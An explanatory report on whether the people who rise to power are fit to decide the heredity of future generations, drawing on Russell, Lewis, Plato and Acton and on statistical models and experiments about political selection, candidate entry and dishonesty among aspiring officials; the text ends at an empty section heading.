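# Who rises to power, and whether leaders represent the best of a population

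## The claim and its classic statements

Political selection is the process that determines which members of a population come to hold public office. Since antiquity, writers have complained that the people who reach positions of authority are ambitious, confident or ruthless more often than they are wise. In the twentieth century, writers began to apply this complaint to control over human heredity. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children or which genes pass to them. Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. Either would give somebody a say over what later human beings are like. A custodian, in this report, is a person or body with the power to decide which traits future people will have. The claim is that those who rise to power are the wrong people to be custodians.

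### Russell and the average official

In *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued against the eugenists of his day. He was answering a lecture given the year before by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had described an attractive future in which scientific discovery served human happiness. Russell replied that long experience of statesmen and governments had made him sceptical, and he feared that science would instead serve the power of dominant groups. The two men were closer on state breeding. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, Haldane made fun of the "eugenic official", part policeman, part priest and part procurer, who would haul citizens off to a partner chosen by a medical board. He expected biology to achieve the eugenists' aims by other means.

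Russell supposed that governments would acquire the right to sterilise people they thought undesirable as parents. They would use it at first to reduce "imbecility", which he called a most desirable object. Later, officials would treat opposition to the government as proof of imbecility and sterilise rebels of all kinds. They would go on to include epileptics, consumptives and drunkards, and eventually everybody who failed the usual school examinations. He granted that average intelligence would rise, perhaps greatly, but doubted that genius would do as well, since no board would have approved Dickens's father, the model for the feckless debtor Mr Micawber, as a parent.

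Russell's main argument concerns breeding for desired types. He imagined moral standards changing enough for one man to father a vast number of children by many women. Scientists who imagine such a scheme, he wrote, assume that people like themselves would run it. He compared them with campaigners for women's suffrage who expected the woman voter to resemble the feminist who had won her the vote, and with socialists who expected idealists to run the socialist state. But a successful reform passes to the average citizen, he argued, so the average official would choose which types to multiply. Prime ministers and bishops might father half the next generation. Russell declined to judge whether this would be an improvement because, he said, he had no hope of becoming either. If state officials, presumably elderly doctors, made the choice, he suspected that they would breed "a subservient population,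 convenient to rulers but incapable of initiative".

This passage describes two mechanisms. The first is dilution, in which the people who found a programme because they care about its purpose are succeeded by people for whom it is just a job. The second is self-interest, because docile subjects are easier to rule. Neither requires officials to be worse than anyone else, since a person of average self-interest who could choose the next generation's temperament would be somewhat tempted to make it docile. Russell drew the same conclusion from the chemistry of emotion. If physiologists learned to control temperament through the glands, the state could dispose the children of the powerful to command and the children of workers to obey. Its administrators would have no more sense than the men who ran education in 1924, because technical knowledge does not make people's aims sensible.

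He also saw why science could not easily improve the rulers themselves. He imagined an international secret society of physiologists kidnapping all the world's rulers on the same day and injecting them with a substance to make them benevolent. But the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting army recruits to make them ferocious.

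Russell should have been more suspicious of his assumption that the founders of a programme would have better aims than the officials who inherited it. His own essay is poor evidence for it. He wrote of "uncivilized races", and he thought one attraction of a world government was that it might make subject races less prolific. Governments did go on to run eugenic programmes, so his forecast about officials can be checked against their record, but a programme run by Russell would also have carried some ugly opinions into the next generation.

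### Lewis and the Conditioners

C. S. Lewis (1944), a scholar of English literature and defender of Christianity, expressed a similar fear in *The Abolition of Man*, but his argument did not depend on officials. He examined the phrase "Man's conquest of Nature" through three examples: the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. People who own or sell these things can withhold them from others. The public that enjoys aeroplanes and wireless is also the target of bombs and propaganda. When people use contraception for selective breeding, one generation decides what another will be like without its consent. Lewis concluded that what we call man's power over nature is power that some people exercise over others, "with Nature as its instrument".

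Lewis then extended the argument across generations. Each generation shapes the ones after it and resists the influence of the ones before it. If one generation gains the ability to shape its descendants as it pleases, everyone born later will have less power, however advanced their machines. Only a minority of that generation would hold this ability, so the conquest of nature would end with billions of people ruled by a few hundred, whom Lewis called the Conditioners.

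Lewis expected no kindness from the Conditioners because they would stand outside the morality that could give them a reason for it. Teachers have always tried to mould the young, but the same morality bound them and their pupils. Lewis called this morality the Tao and found it in Christian, Platonic, Stoic and Chinese tradition. The Conditioners, by contrast, can manufacture conscience. They must decide, for instance, whether people should go on caring about posterity, and they cannot consult their own sense of duty, because that sense is one of the things they are deciding about. With no motive left that they can regard as valid, they have only "I want" to act on. Some of their wants may be benevolent, but they would have no ground for preferring these to the others, and Lewis traced all of them to such causes as heredity, digestion and the weather. He denied that he was assuming the Conditioners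 were bad men, and he added that he was not speaking of the corrupting influence of power.

The argument rests on a contestable claim about ethics, and it applies only to people who have stepped outside morality altogether. A doctor who edits an embryo to spare a child a disease is still acting on an old and ordinary value. It is also not obvious that people lose a motive when they learn where it came from, since parents who learn about the hormones behind their affection go on loving their children. Haldane made a related point against Lewis's religious broadcasts in *A Scientist Strikes Back*, two essays of the later 1940s, arguing that people can see that one man is taller than another without an absolute standard of height, and can resolve to behave better without an absolute standard of goodness. Lewis could fairly reply that parents cannot rewrite parental affection, whereas a Conditioner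 can. But the worry is then about how much power the Conditioner has, and it would apply even to a morally good one.

Haldane also defended scientists as a class. He wrote that very few scientists of note outside Germany and Italy had become fascists, whereas a much larger fraction of the clergy, lawyers and writers had given way. He thought that scientists on the whole live up to their moral standards as often as other people, and perhaps a little more often. He gave no figures. In the same essay he celebrated that men had cleared Mammon off a sixth of the planet's surface, meaning the Soviet Union under Stalin, which is awkward for his defence of scientists' judgement.

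In the newspaper essay *Is Progress Possible?*, Lewis (1958) supplied the premise about character that he had earlier left out. He wrote that talk of man taking charge of his own destiny can only mean that some men will take charge of the destiny of others, and that they will be "none perfect; some greedy, cruel and dishonest". He asked whether anyone had found a new reason why power should not corrupt this time. He was particularly alarmed by the prospect of specialists holding power. A doctor can tell a patient that he will die without a treatment, but is no better qualified than anyone else to judge whether life is worth having on those terms. In a passage that The Marginalian (2016) quotes, Lewis defended democracy because he thought nobody was fit for unchecked power over other people, and rejected slavery because he saw "no men fit to be masters".

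### Reluctant rulers and corrupting office

The older half of the claim is about government in general. In Plato's dialogue *The Republic*, written about 378 BC, Socrates argues that decent people will not rule for money or honour. They rule only to escape a penalty, the greatest of which is to live under someone worse than themselves. In a city of good men, he says, citizens would compete to stay out of office as they now compete to get in. In Book VII, available in English on Contextus, he adds that those who take office should not love ruling, because rivals who do will fight over it and destroy themselves and the city. In the translation that the study guide Shmoop quotes, the best-governed city is the one whose future rulers are "least eager to rule".

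Plato wanted the city to compel philosophers to rule, because they have a better life to go back to, and he was willing to trust such rulers with great power. Haldane pointed out that Plato was an early proponent of marriage "by numbers".

The most famous sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", comes from a letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* that the historian Lord Acton wrote in April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, a historian of the papacy. Creighton held that scholars should judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. Acton wanted the presumption to run against them, and more strongly the more power they had, because history has to make up for the courts that never tried them. Right after the line about power, he makes a different claim, that "Great men are almost always bad men", even when they have influence without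 authority, which, if true, would mean that something was wrong with them before they held any office.

Acton supported both claims with names. His list of wicked people in authority includes Luther, Calvin, Cromwell and Louis XIV, and he cited reports that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered the extirpation of a clan. A list of guilty rulers cannot show that rulers are worse than other people, who have fewer chances to order such crimes. The historian Herbert Butterfield, whose criticism is available in the online library Eliohs, pointed out that if office corrupts its holders, that might excuse a pope as easily as condemn him. Yet Acton used the maxim as a reason for making no allowances. If the office does the damage, choosing better people for it will not help much.

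### The claim in steps

From these writers one can assemble an argument that has testable parts:

1. The ambitious seek power. Self-selection, the part of political selection in which people decide for themselves whether to seek a position, favours those who want it most.
2. The people who choose among the candidates, whether voters, parties or company boards, reward the wrong traits.
3. Organisations filter out the good on the way up. The extreme case is negative selection, in which superiors promote the less able or the more compliant, usually because they fear rivals.
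4. Office corrupts those who reach it.
5. Power-holders would therefore make bad custodians.

Russell (1938) wrote more carefully about how people rise in *Power*. He argued that where no aristocracy or hereditary monarchy limits the field, those who most desire power are generally the most likely to get it, so posts open to everyone fill up with people who are exceptionally fond of power. This is hard to reconcile with his 1924 description of the average official. He also held that different types of organisation bring different types of people to the top. There were presumably men like Lenin in the twelfth century, but history does not know of them. If he was right, what gets filtered out depends on the organisation and has to be studied case by case.

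Some parts of the claim can be true while others are false. If a survey found that ministers are more callous than their constituents, the reason could be that callous people seek the post or that the post makes people callous. To separate these explanations, researchers must follow the same people before and after they gain power, or assign power at random, as some experiments do. Even if the earlier parts of the claim are true, the conclusion about custodians also requires showing that power-holders' faults would affect their choice of traits and that an alternative, such as parents, markets or chance, would do better. Russell at least raised this comparison when he said he did not feel sure that elderly medical men would be preferable to Nature.

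*Competence* means the abilities a post needs, such as reasoning, judgement and knowledge. *Character* is how a person treats others and uses power, including their honesty and concern for others. Acton's complaint was about character, and he would hardly have denied that the leaders he condemned were able. Psychologists distinguish *leader emergence*, which happens when others see or choose someone as a leader, from *leader effectiveness*, which is how well the group does, or how well observers judge the leader to perform, once the leader is in place. If people choose leaders for the wrong traits, some traits should help a person emerge as a leader without helping the group. Many studies measure bad character using the *dark triad*, a set of three correlated traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (cold manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt). *Descriptive representation*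 is the degree to which office-holders resemble the population in characteristics such as class, sex and education. A parliament of millionaires would be unrepresentative in this sense but could still be honest and able.

Many of the findings are correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so an *r* of 0.3 leaves 91 per cent of the differences between people unexplained. A correlation alone does not show which thing caused the other.

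### Not the best, worse than average, unfit

People who distrust leaders tend to confuse three conclusions that need quite different evidence. The weakest is that leaders are not the best of a population. It is almost certainly true, since one wiser person outside the cabinet is enough to establish it. Even Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, conceded this in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He ranked the most illustrious statesmen very high in ability, but warned that an English cabinet minister who was also a great landowner might stand several grades lower, because social advantages do so much to make a statesman prominent.

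The claim that leaders are worse than average is far stronger than the claim that they are not the best, and to establish it researchers must measure leaders and a representative sample of the population on the same scale. If a hundred people were ranked by wisdom and the prime minister came seventieth from the bottom, thirty people would be wiser than she is, but she would still be well above average. The ranking for honesty may be different, so a group of leaders could be cleverer than the public but less honest. Sortition, which means filling posts by lottery, should improve matters if leaders are below average in the respects that matter, but should make things worse if they are above average, even if they are not the best.

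The claim that leaders are unfit to design people, which includes Lewis's argument, is about their fitness for a task rather than how they compare with other people. The best swimmer in a village is still unfit to swim the Atlantic. The claim would therefore not be refuted if politicians scored above the public on every test of competence and character, or proved if they scored below it, since people of modest gifts do many jobs well. Assessing it requires examining how much of human nature leaders can change and whether the people who inherit the change can undo it.

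## What selecting for ambition does to the other traits of those selected

Competition for office selects people for a mixture of ambition, energy, charm, connections and luck. Its effect on another trait, such as wisdom, depends on how closely that trait correlates with the mixture and how severe the selection is. So even if Russell was right that open competition brings the people who most desire power to the top, it doesn't follow from this alone that they are unwise or cruel. Animal breeders face the same problem, since a herd bred for milk may change in other ways too, and they can calculate such changes using little more than averages.

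### One person in a thousand

In a simple model, everyone in a country has a selection score, which sums up whatever helps a person reach high office, and the people with the highest scores become leaders. Scores and traits are easiest to compare in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person and the average, and on IQ tests it is 15 points. In the model, scores and traits both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above the average and 2.3% are more than two.

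The *selection intensity* is how far the leaders' average score lies above everyone's average, in standard deviations. On a bell curve it depends only on the fraction who become leaders. It is 1.75 if one person in ten does, 3.37 if one in a thousand does and 4.95 if one in a million does. The correlation *r* between the score and a trait determines how much of this advantage carries over to the trait. People who are one standard deviation above average on the score are, on average, *r* standard deviations above average on the trait. So:

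average of the trait among leaders = *r* × selection intensity

Suppose one person in a thousand becomes a leader and wisdom correlates 0.2 with the score. Leaders then average 0.2 × 3.37 = 0.67 standard deviations above the mean in wisdom, so the typical leader is wiser than about three quarters of the population. About 5% of leaders are among the wisest 1%, five times the share a lottery would produce, but about a quarter are less wise than the average citizen. In a country of a million people, the wisest 1% number ten thousand, and fewer than fifty of them are among the thousand leaders. The single wisest person has about a 1.5% chance of being a leader. Stricter selection would not help much, because even if only one person in a million became a leader, leaders would average only about one standard deviation above the mean in wisdom.

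If ruthlessness correlates 0.1 with the score, leaders average 0.34 standard deviations above the public's mean for ruthlessness, which would be hard to notice in any one of them. (Both correlations are invented, though psychologists have measured how dark traits relate to leader emergence.) But the share of people more than two standard deviations above that mean rises from 2.3% in the public to about 4.7% among leaders. A cabinet of twenty would contain about one such person on average, compared with one in every two cabinets if a lottery filled the posts. So leaders can be both wiser and more ruthless than the public on average, even though most of them are not extreme in either trait.

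With one person in a thousand becoming a leader, other correlations give these results:

| Correlation of trait with score | Leaders' average (standard deviations) | Leaders more than 2 standard deviations above the mean | Leaders in the population's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.68 | 36% | 23% |
| 0.2 | +0.67 | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | +0.34 | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 1% |
| −0.1 | −0.34 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
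| −0.2 | −0.67 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

When the correlation *r* between ambition and another trait is zero, selecting for ambition makes leaders a random sample of the population in that trait, however fierce the competition. If a country gave office purely to the most ambitious, and ambition had nothing to do with wisdom, its leaders would be about as wise as the public on average. Anyone who thinks leaders are less wise than that therefore needs a reason to expect a negative correlation between wisdom and gaining office. For example, wise people might avoid office, as Plato thought, or voters might dislike candidates who admit doubt.

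The example assumes everybody competes. Suppose instead that one person in a hundred stands for office, for reasons unrelated to wisdom, and voters choose one candidate in ten. The country still has one leader per thousand people, but the intensity is only 1.75, and the leaders' average wisdom falls from 0.67 to 0.35. The formula also assumes a straight-line relationship between score and trait. If a little ruthlessness helps a career but a lot ends it, the formula will overstate the number of very ruthless leaders.

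### Why the best are mostly left out

The same gap between good and best appears wherever several things contribute to success. In *Why the tails come apart*, Gregory Lewis (2015) observed that the average player in America's National Basketball Association is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in it. He explains this by the greater number of people just below the extreme. Suppose that wealth depends on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. People four standard deviations above average in intelligence will usually be richer than people three above. But if intelligence follows a bell curve, about forty times as many people are at least three standard deviations above average as are at least four. Some of that larger group will also be exceptionally conscientious, so the richest person is likely to be one of them.

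Even a small amount of luck can have a large effect when there are few places. An article in *Significance* magazine described a simulation of 100,000 doctoral students, each with random scores for merit and luck between 0 and 100. Merit counted for 95% of the selection decision and luck for 5%, and the 450 students with the highest combined scores became professors. With these numbers, the professors' average merit is about 99 and their average luck about 86, and only about 37% of the 450 students with the most merit become professors. Nearly everyone close to the cut-off has excellent merit, so selection among them depends on luck. The professors still have far more merit than the average student, but only slightly more than the students who narrowly missed out.

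### Why ambition and wisdom can look opposed

Ambition and wisdom can be negatively correlated among politicians even if they are unrelated in the population, so people who notice that the most ambitious politicians are seldom the wisest may be wrong to conclude that ambition drives out wisdom. If a country added each person's ambition to their wisdom and appointed the one person in a thousand with the highest total, its leaders would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on both traits. But among those leaders, the correlation between ambition and wisdom would be about −0.87.

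This happens because a person of middling wisdom needs enormous ambition to reach the required total, and vice versa. People who are middling in both never become leaders, so they are missing from any sample of leaders. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. The trade-off is real among leaders, so a party choosing its chief from its ministers could reasonably take modest ambition as a sign of wisdom. But it would be a mistake to infer that ambitious people in the general public are less wise than their neighbours.

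The effect is much weaker if other things also help people reach office. If ambition correlates 0.5 with the selection score and wisdom 0.2, and the two are unrelated in the population, their correlation among leaders is only about −0.11. A strong negative correlation among real leaders would therefore suggest either that these two traits almost completely determine who rises, or that they are negatively correlated in the population as well. Researchers would need to measure people who never reached office to tell which.

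### When success is mostly luck

The formula assumes that a higher score is always better evidence of the trait. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that this assumption can fail for the very highest scores. In one of their simulations, described by the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, five million players each played fifty rounds of a game, succeeding or failing in each round. Players differed in skill and in how strongly the result of one round affected their chances in the next. The players with the most successes tended to be less skilled than those just below them.

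Two invented players show why. The first is skilled, wins 70% of rounds and gets no help from earlier wins, so he would win all fifty rounds about twice in a hundred million games. The second has a 50% chance of winning the first round and a 99% chance of winning any round that follows a win, so he would win all fifty in about 31% of games. A perfect record is thus strong evidence that each win depended heavily on the one before, and skill makes little difference when one win almost guarantees the next. A very good but imperfect record is more likely to come from a player who had to keep earning his wins. The researchers' real-life comparison was Bill Gates, whose mother's connection with the chairman of IBM helped him win an early contract.

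*A normative theory of luck* points out that the reversal requires dependency to vary more between players than skill does. If dependency is unrelated to skill, players with perfect records are still more skilled on average than the whole five million, because skill helps a little even when dependency is high.

*A normative theory of luck* analyzes 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008, and its results fit the model. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked, on average, no higher than 40 to 45. The acts whose next singles did best on average had reached only positions 22 to 30. Ordinary luck would explain why top acts fall back, but not why slightly less successful acts overtake them. In politics, too, early success plausibly makes later success more likely, since winning an election brings donors, staff and name recognition, but a pop chart is weak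 evidence of how strong this effect is.

Employers may even have good reason to make later success depend on early success. Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) modelled an organisation trying to identify the abler of two rivals from rough measures of performance. They found that the best-designed process favours whoever does well early, even when noise far outweighs the differences in ability, so early luck persists. When early success makes later success more likely, succeeding after a setback can be stronger evidence of quality than succeeding twice. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, worked through cases in which half of all people are high quality and an early success raises everyone's chance of another, but most for low-quality people. In one such case, someone who succeeds twice has a 64% chance of being high quality, while someone who fails and then succeeds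 has an 87% chance, because so few low-quality people recover from a failure. Denrell and colleagues also found that Canadian ice hockey players who reached the top league without early selection for the junior league scored more points and earned more than those who had been selected.

### Repeated selection and long tails

Leaders usually pass through many rounds of selection, and whether each round raises the average ability of the survivors also depends on the kind of luck involved. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated fifty firms, about half of them highly skilled. A firm's performance was its skill plus its luck, which was drawn at entry and never changed. Each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. But when luck came from a long-tailed distribution, in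 which extreme luck is much more common, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly half. This happened because only firms with extreme performance survived for very long, and their performance was due to extreme luck.

When the firms drew new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms rose under both distributions, because no firm could survive on one lucky draw. A politician who faces a new and different test in each post is like one of these firms, while one whose lasting advantage is a famous surname is like a firm that keeps its first draw.

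Psychologists disagree about how common long tails are in human performance. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that individual performance does not follow a bell curve. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013) replied that extreme departures from the curve could come from the measures used. They argued that a fair test must, among other things, include the full range of performers and compare people in similar jobs. Even a confirmed long tail would not settle the matter for leaders, since it could come from skill instead of luck.

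### Success by gambling

In the simulations so far, people have no control over their luck. Ambitious people can also seek luck by taking risks, and the less able have more reason to do so. *Too Good To Be True* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) gives the example of a politician of unknown ability who arranges a summit with a rogue leader, which could be a spectacular success or an abject failure. In the paper's model, an official knows whether he is good or bad and wants to keep his job. He cannot change his average result but can make his results more or less variable, and his employer sees the result but not the risk he took. If officials can reduce this variability enough, the bad ones gamble more than the good ones, and a sensible employer keeps only those whose results are moderately good.

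Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose good officials' results average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and bad officials' results average 0, with a standard deviation of 2. A good official is then more than twice as likely as a bad one to get a result near 1, but a bad official is about 65 times as likely as a good one to get a result near 5. If a country has equal numbers of each and promotes everyone whose result is above 2.85, about 70% of those promoted will be bad. If bad officials gambled no more than good ones, about 94% of those promoted would be good.

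Even though ability improves results and nobody wants incompetent leaders, leaders can end up worse than average if voters or employers reward the biggest successes without asking how much risk people took to achieve them. Denrell and Fang (2010) made a similar point in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, arguing that correctly forecasting a huge hit can be a sign of poor judgement, even when it makes managers and entrepreneurs rich or wins them promotion. One remedy is a lower standard, which can tie selection more closely to ability, according to *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020), a model of contests in which people choose their own risks. Weak contestants have less need to gamble when a good result, rather than an extraordinary one, is enough to get them through.

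## Who puts themselves forward

Most people never run for office. Change Research (2026), an American polling firm, found in July that only 28% of voters had thought about running. If the people who run are less able or less honest than those who don't, even careful voters will have a poor set of candidates to choose from. Two economic models explain why this might happen, but they differ on whether higher pay would help.

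### Better things to do

Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, start from the idea that able people give up more when they enter politics. In their model an able person earns more in private life than a less able one, but office is worth the same to both. Its value includes the salary, the prospect of a good job afterwards and what economists call ego rents, meaning the pleasure of status and power. Campaigning costs something, and losers do not get it back. Voters prefer able candidates and can usually recognise them. A person runs only if

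chance of winning × (value of office − private income) ≥ cost of running

Suppose an able lawyer earns $100,000 and a less able one earns $40,000, while office is worth $110,000 and a campaign costs $20,000. The able lawyer will not run even if she is certain to win, because she would spend $20,000 to gain $10,000. The less able lawyer would gain $70,000, so a one-in-three chance of winning is enough for him. If the value of office rises to $150,000, she will run if her chance is at least 40%, but he needs a chance of only about 18%, so he still has the stronger reason to run.

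Even if voters in this model could see every candidate's ability perfectly, they would elect poor politicians whenever the rewards of office were too low, because nobody better would be on the ballot. Higher rewards bring in abler people until everyone who is able and looks able is running. The same reasoning applies to honesty, since dishonest people get more out of office by stealing. When rewards are very low, people who are both honest and competent don't run, and voters may have to choose between candidates who are honest but incompetent and candidates who are competent but dishonest.

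Caselli and Morelli also explain how a country can get stuck with bad politicians. A politician's prestige depends partly on what the public thinks of politicians in general, so talented people have less reason to enter politics when politicians are despised. As a result, two otherwise identical countries can differ in the quality of their politicians, and the difference can last. Mediocre politicians may even hold down the rewards of office to keep abler rivals out. Consistent with this, American state legislators changed their salaries in only 41% of the state-years that Caselli and Morelli checked between 1980 and 1998. But legislators might also leave their salaries alone because voters resent paying politicians.

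Politicians respond to money. Many members of Congress who would otherwise have retired in 1990 ran again because they had to stay until the end of 1992 to collect a much larger pension. This shows that money keeps people in office, but not that it attracts better ones. The model's prediction about pay also depends on higher earners being better at governing, at least on average. Poutvaara and Takalo (2003), in *Candidate Quality*, found that a bigger reward can lower the average quality of candidates if campaigning is expensive enough. In their model, weak candidates crowd into the race, making an able one less likely to reach the final vote.

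### Leaving the work to somebody else

*Paying Politicians* (Messner and Polborn, 2003) considers a single post that nobody much wants, such as a seat on a university committee. Everyone benefits if a competent person fills it, and voters elect the best person who stands. Serving is a burden, though standing is not. The least able person will win only if nobody else stands, so he should stand if he would rather do the job than leave it empty. An abler person has to consider that if she doesn't stand, somebody else will probably do the job tolerably well.

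In one of their examples, each citizen gets no benefit if a post is left empty, a benefit of 1 if the least able candidate fills it, and up to 1.4 if another candidate does. The post is unpaid, and whoever serves gives up at least 0.5. The least able candidate finds the job worth doing, and so stands, with a probability of 98%. The others can expect at least 0.98 if they don't stand, but at most 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 if they serve, so only the least able candidate ever stands, however many better ones there are.

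Plato expected decent people to take office to avoid being ruled by somebody worse. In this example, that penalty is too small to persuade anybody to serve, because putting up with a mediocre official is less trouble than doing the job oneself.

A modest pay rise can make an abler person less likely to stand. It makes the post more attractive to her, but it also makes a weaker person more likely to stand, which gives her more reason to stay out. Suppose a rise worth 0.5 increases the chance that the weaker person stands from 16% to 84%. Serving is now worth 0.5 more to the abler person, but staying out is worth 0.68 more, so she is less likely to stand. A large enough rise will still persuade her to stand.

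In the model, barring one of two equally promising candidates in advance can help, because the other can no longer leave the job to them. In Messner and Polborn's example, this increases the expected benefit to citizens by about 9%. A committee filling such a post may do best to ask the strongest candidate last, when she knows that everyone else has refused.

The model doesn't apply when people are eager for the job, so it is a poor guide to presidential elections. It better fits New Hampshire's legislature, which paid its members $200 for a two-year term, and it might fit an unpaid panel that approves changes to embryos. In both models, weak candidates come forward more readily than strong ones. But Swedish politicians are more capable than the average Swede, which suggests that this does not necessarily determine who ends up in office.

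### Who wants to work for the government

Two teams of researchers have tested whether dishonest people prefer government jobs. Both used dice because nobody can prove that a person lied about one roll, but a long run of reported lucky rolls reveals a liar.

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Honest students would have averaged 147 points, but the median student reported 164, and about a third reported totals that fewer than 1% of honest students would reach. Students who reported more than the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job, though this difference was only marginally statistically significant. The evidence was stronger across the full range of scores, where an increase of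 one standard deviation in points was associated with an increase of 4.2 percentage points in the chance of wanting a government job. Students who kept more of a gift of money instead of donating it to charity were also more likely to want a government job.

To test whether the dice game predicted behaviour at work, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the prize, and compared their scores with records from surprise visits to their health centres. Nurses who reported above-median scores were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent without good reason. Among the students, cheating was unrelated to ability, so the civil service examination would not have kept the cheats out.

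The pattern was the reverse in Denmark. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number, watched a die roll on the screen and reported which number they had thought of. They won two kroner if the number they reported matched the roll. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated an estimated 36% of the time, and the others 46%.

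One explanation is that corruption sustains itself, because a service in which officials take bribes attracts people who want to take them, while a clean service offers such people little. Barfort and colleagues could not test this, because all their students were considering jobs in the same clean government. They did find evidence for another explanation, pay. New graduates in these subjects earn about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month less in the Danish public sector than in private firms. Students who cared a lot about wages cheated more and were much less likely to want public service, while students who gave more to charity cheated less and were more likely to want it. These two motives accounted for about 30% of the gap in cheating.

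The researchers also asked the students which sector they would choose at various rates of pay. At higher rates of public pay, the students who chose the public sector were less honest on average, and once it paid at least 10,000 kroner a month more than the private sector, they cheated more than those who chose the private sector. In many poorer countries with corrupt governments, public jobs pay better than private ones. Pay could therefore explain part of the difference between Bangalore and Copenhagen, but comparing two countries cannot show how much. This complicates Caselli and Morelli's advice, because a pay rise that attracts abler people may also attract greedier ones.

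All these students were choosing ordinary careers, mostly as officials. People who run for election may differ from them, since a candidate has to ask strangers for votes and can expect to lose.

### Telling villagers why they should stand

*Good Politicians* (Gulzar and Khan, 2024) reports an experiment run before the 2015 elections for new village councils in the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Field workers approached 9,310 randomly chosen citizens in 192 villages. All were men, according to J-PAL's *Motivating Citizens to Seek Political Office in Pakistan*. In 72 villages the field workers described office as a way to help the community, in another 72 they described it as a way to gain respect, status and influence, and in the remaining 48 they explained only how to stand.

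In the villages that heard about status, 2.1% of the men ran for office. In those that heard about helping others, the share was 1.8 percentage points higher, and the men were more than twice as likely to win a seat. A year later, Gulzar and Khan compared each council's budget with what residents said they wanted. The mismatch was 13% smaller in the villages that had heard about helping others than in those that had heard about status. Compared with hearing only the instructions, hearing about helping others raised the share of men who ran by about one percentage point, and hearing about status lowered it by about the same amount, but chance could more easily explain these smaller differences.

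The appeals made a difference only when field workers delivered them at public meetings. In private conversations, it did not matter which reason they gave. Perhaps neighbours encouraged public-spirited men to stand, or perhaps these men liked being seen to stand for a good reason. The winners may also have been no better than other men but felt bound by what the whole village had heard. J-PAL suggests that the appeal to service attracted more educated candidates, which would mean it changed who ran.

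In a national survey in 2022, 81% of Pakistanis agreed that people enter politics to gain influence and status, and only 28% that they do so to serve their community. The experiment suggests that this cynicism is partly self-fulfilling, because it discourages people who would have served. Many others may never stand simply because nobody asks them. *Motivating Political Candidacy and Performance*, an earlier version of the study, reports that encouraging randomly chosen citizens to stand made them five times as likely to do so.

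In this experiment, a good politician is one who spends money as residents wish. That is a sensible test for decisions about drains and street lights, but it would be a worse one for a council with power over heredity, because its voters might wish for something terrible.

### Confidence, dark traits and the love of power

Some people rule themselves out because they underrate themselves. *The Invincible Gender Gap in Political Ambition* (Fox and Lawless) reports surveys of Americans in occupations that commonly lead to politics, such as law, business, education and political activism. In 2001, 59% of the men and 43% of the women had considered running for office. In 2021, the figures were 60% and 40% (Axios, 2022), even though women had become much more prominent in politics. According to Fox and Lawless, the gap exists mainly because women rate their own qualifications lower and fewer people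 encourage them to run. In the 2021 survey, women were about twice as likely as men with equivalent professional credentials to call themselves "not at all qualified" (Change Research).

Women who run raise as much money and win as often as men, so the shortage of women in office begins with the decision to run. This shortage makes parliaments less representative and wastes talent. But it does not show that the men who run are worse than the men who don't, since confidence may be unrelated to wisdom.

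A link between ambition and the dark triad would be more worrying, but it is harder to measure than it seems. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), a study of language models, reprints the Short Dark Triad, a standard questionnaire.

The nine narcissism statements reprinted in that study include "People see me as a natural leader" and "I like to get acquainted with important people". Anyone who plans to run for office has good reason to agree with both, so the questionnaire would show some correlation between narcissism and ambition even if ambitious people were no vainer than others. A correlation between Machiavellianism and ambition would be better evidence, because the Machiavellianism statements concern things like saving up information to use against people later. But under the selection formula, a correlation of 0.1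 or 0.2 would still leave most ambitious people unremarkable in that trait.

Russell feared that some people love power itself. They are hard to identify in elections because office also brings a salary, status and a chance to change policy. Caselli and Morelli count power among the ego rents of office, and their results would hold even if ego rents were the only reason to run. In their model, though, love of power makes office more valuable and so helps draw able people away from better-paid work. It does harm only if the people who feel it most are also worse in other ways.

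A laboratory experiment can isolate the desire for power over others by offering people control over someone else's earnings, with no extra money for themselves, and seeing whether they will pay for it. The experimenter must also rule out the possibility that they are paying only to avoid having a boss.

### From wanting office to being unfit for it

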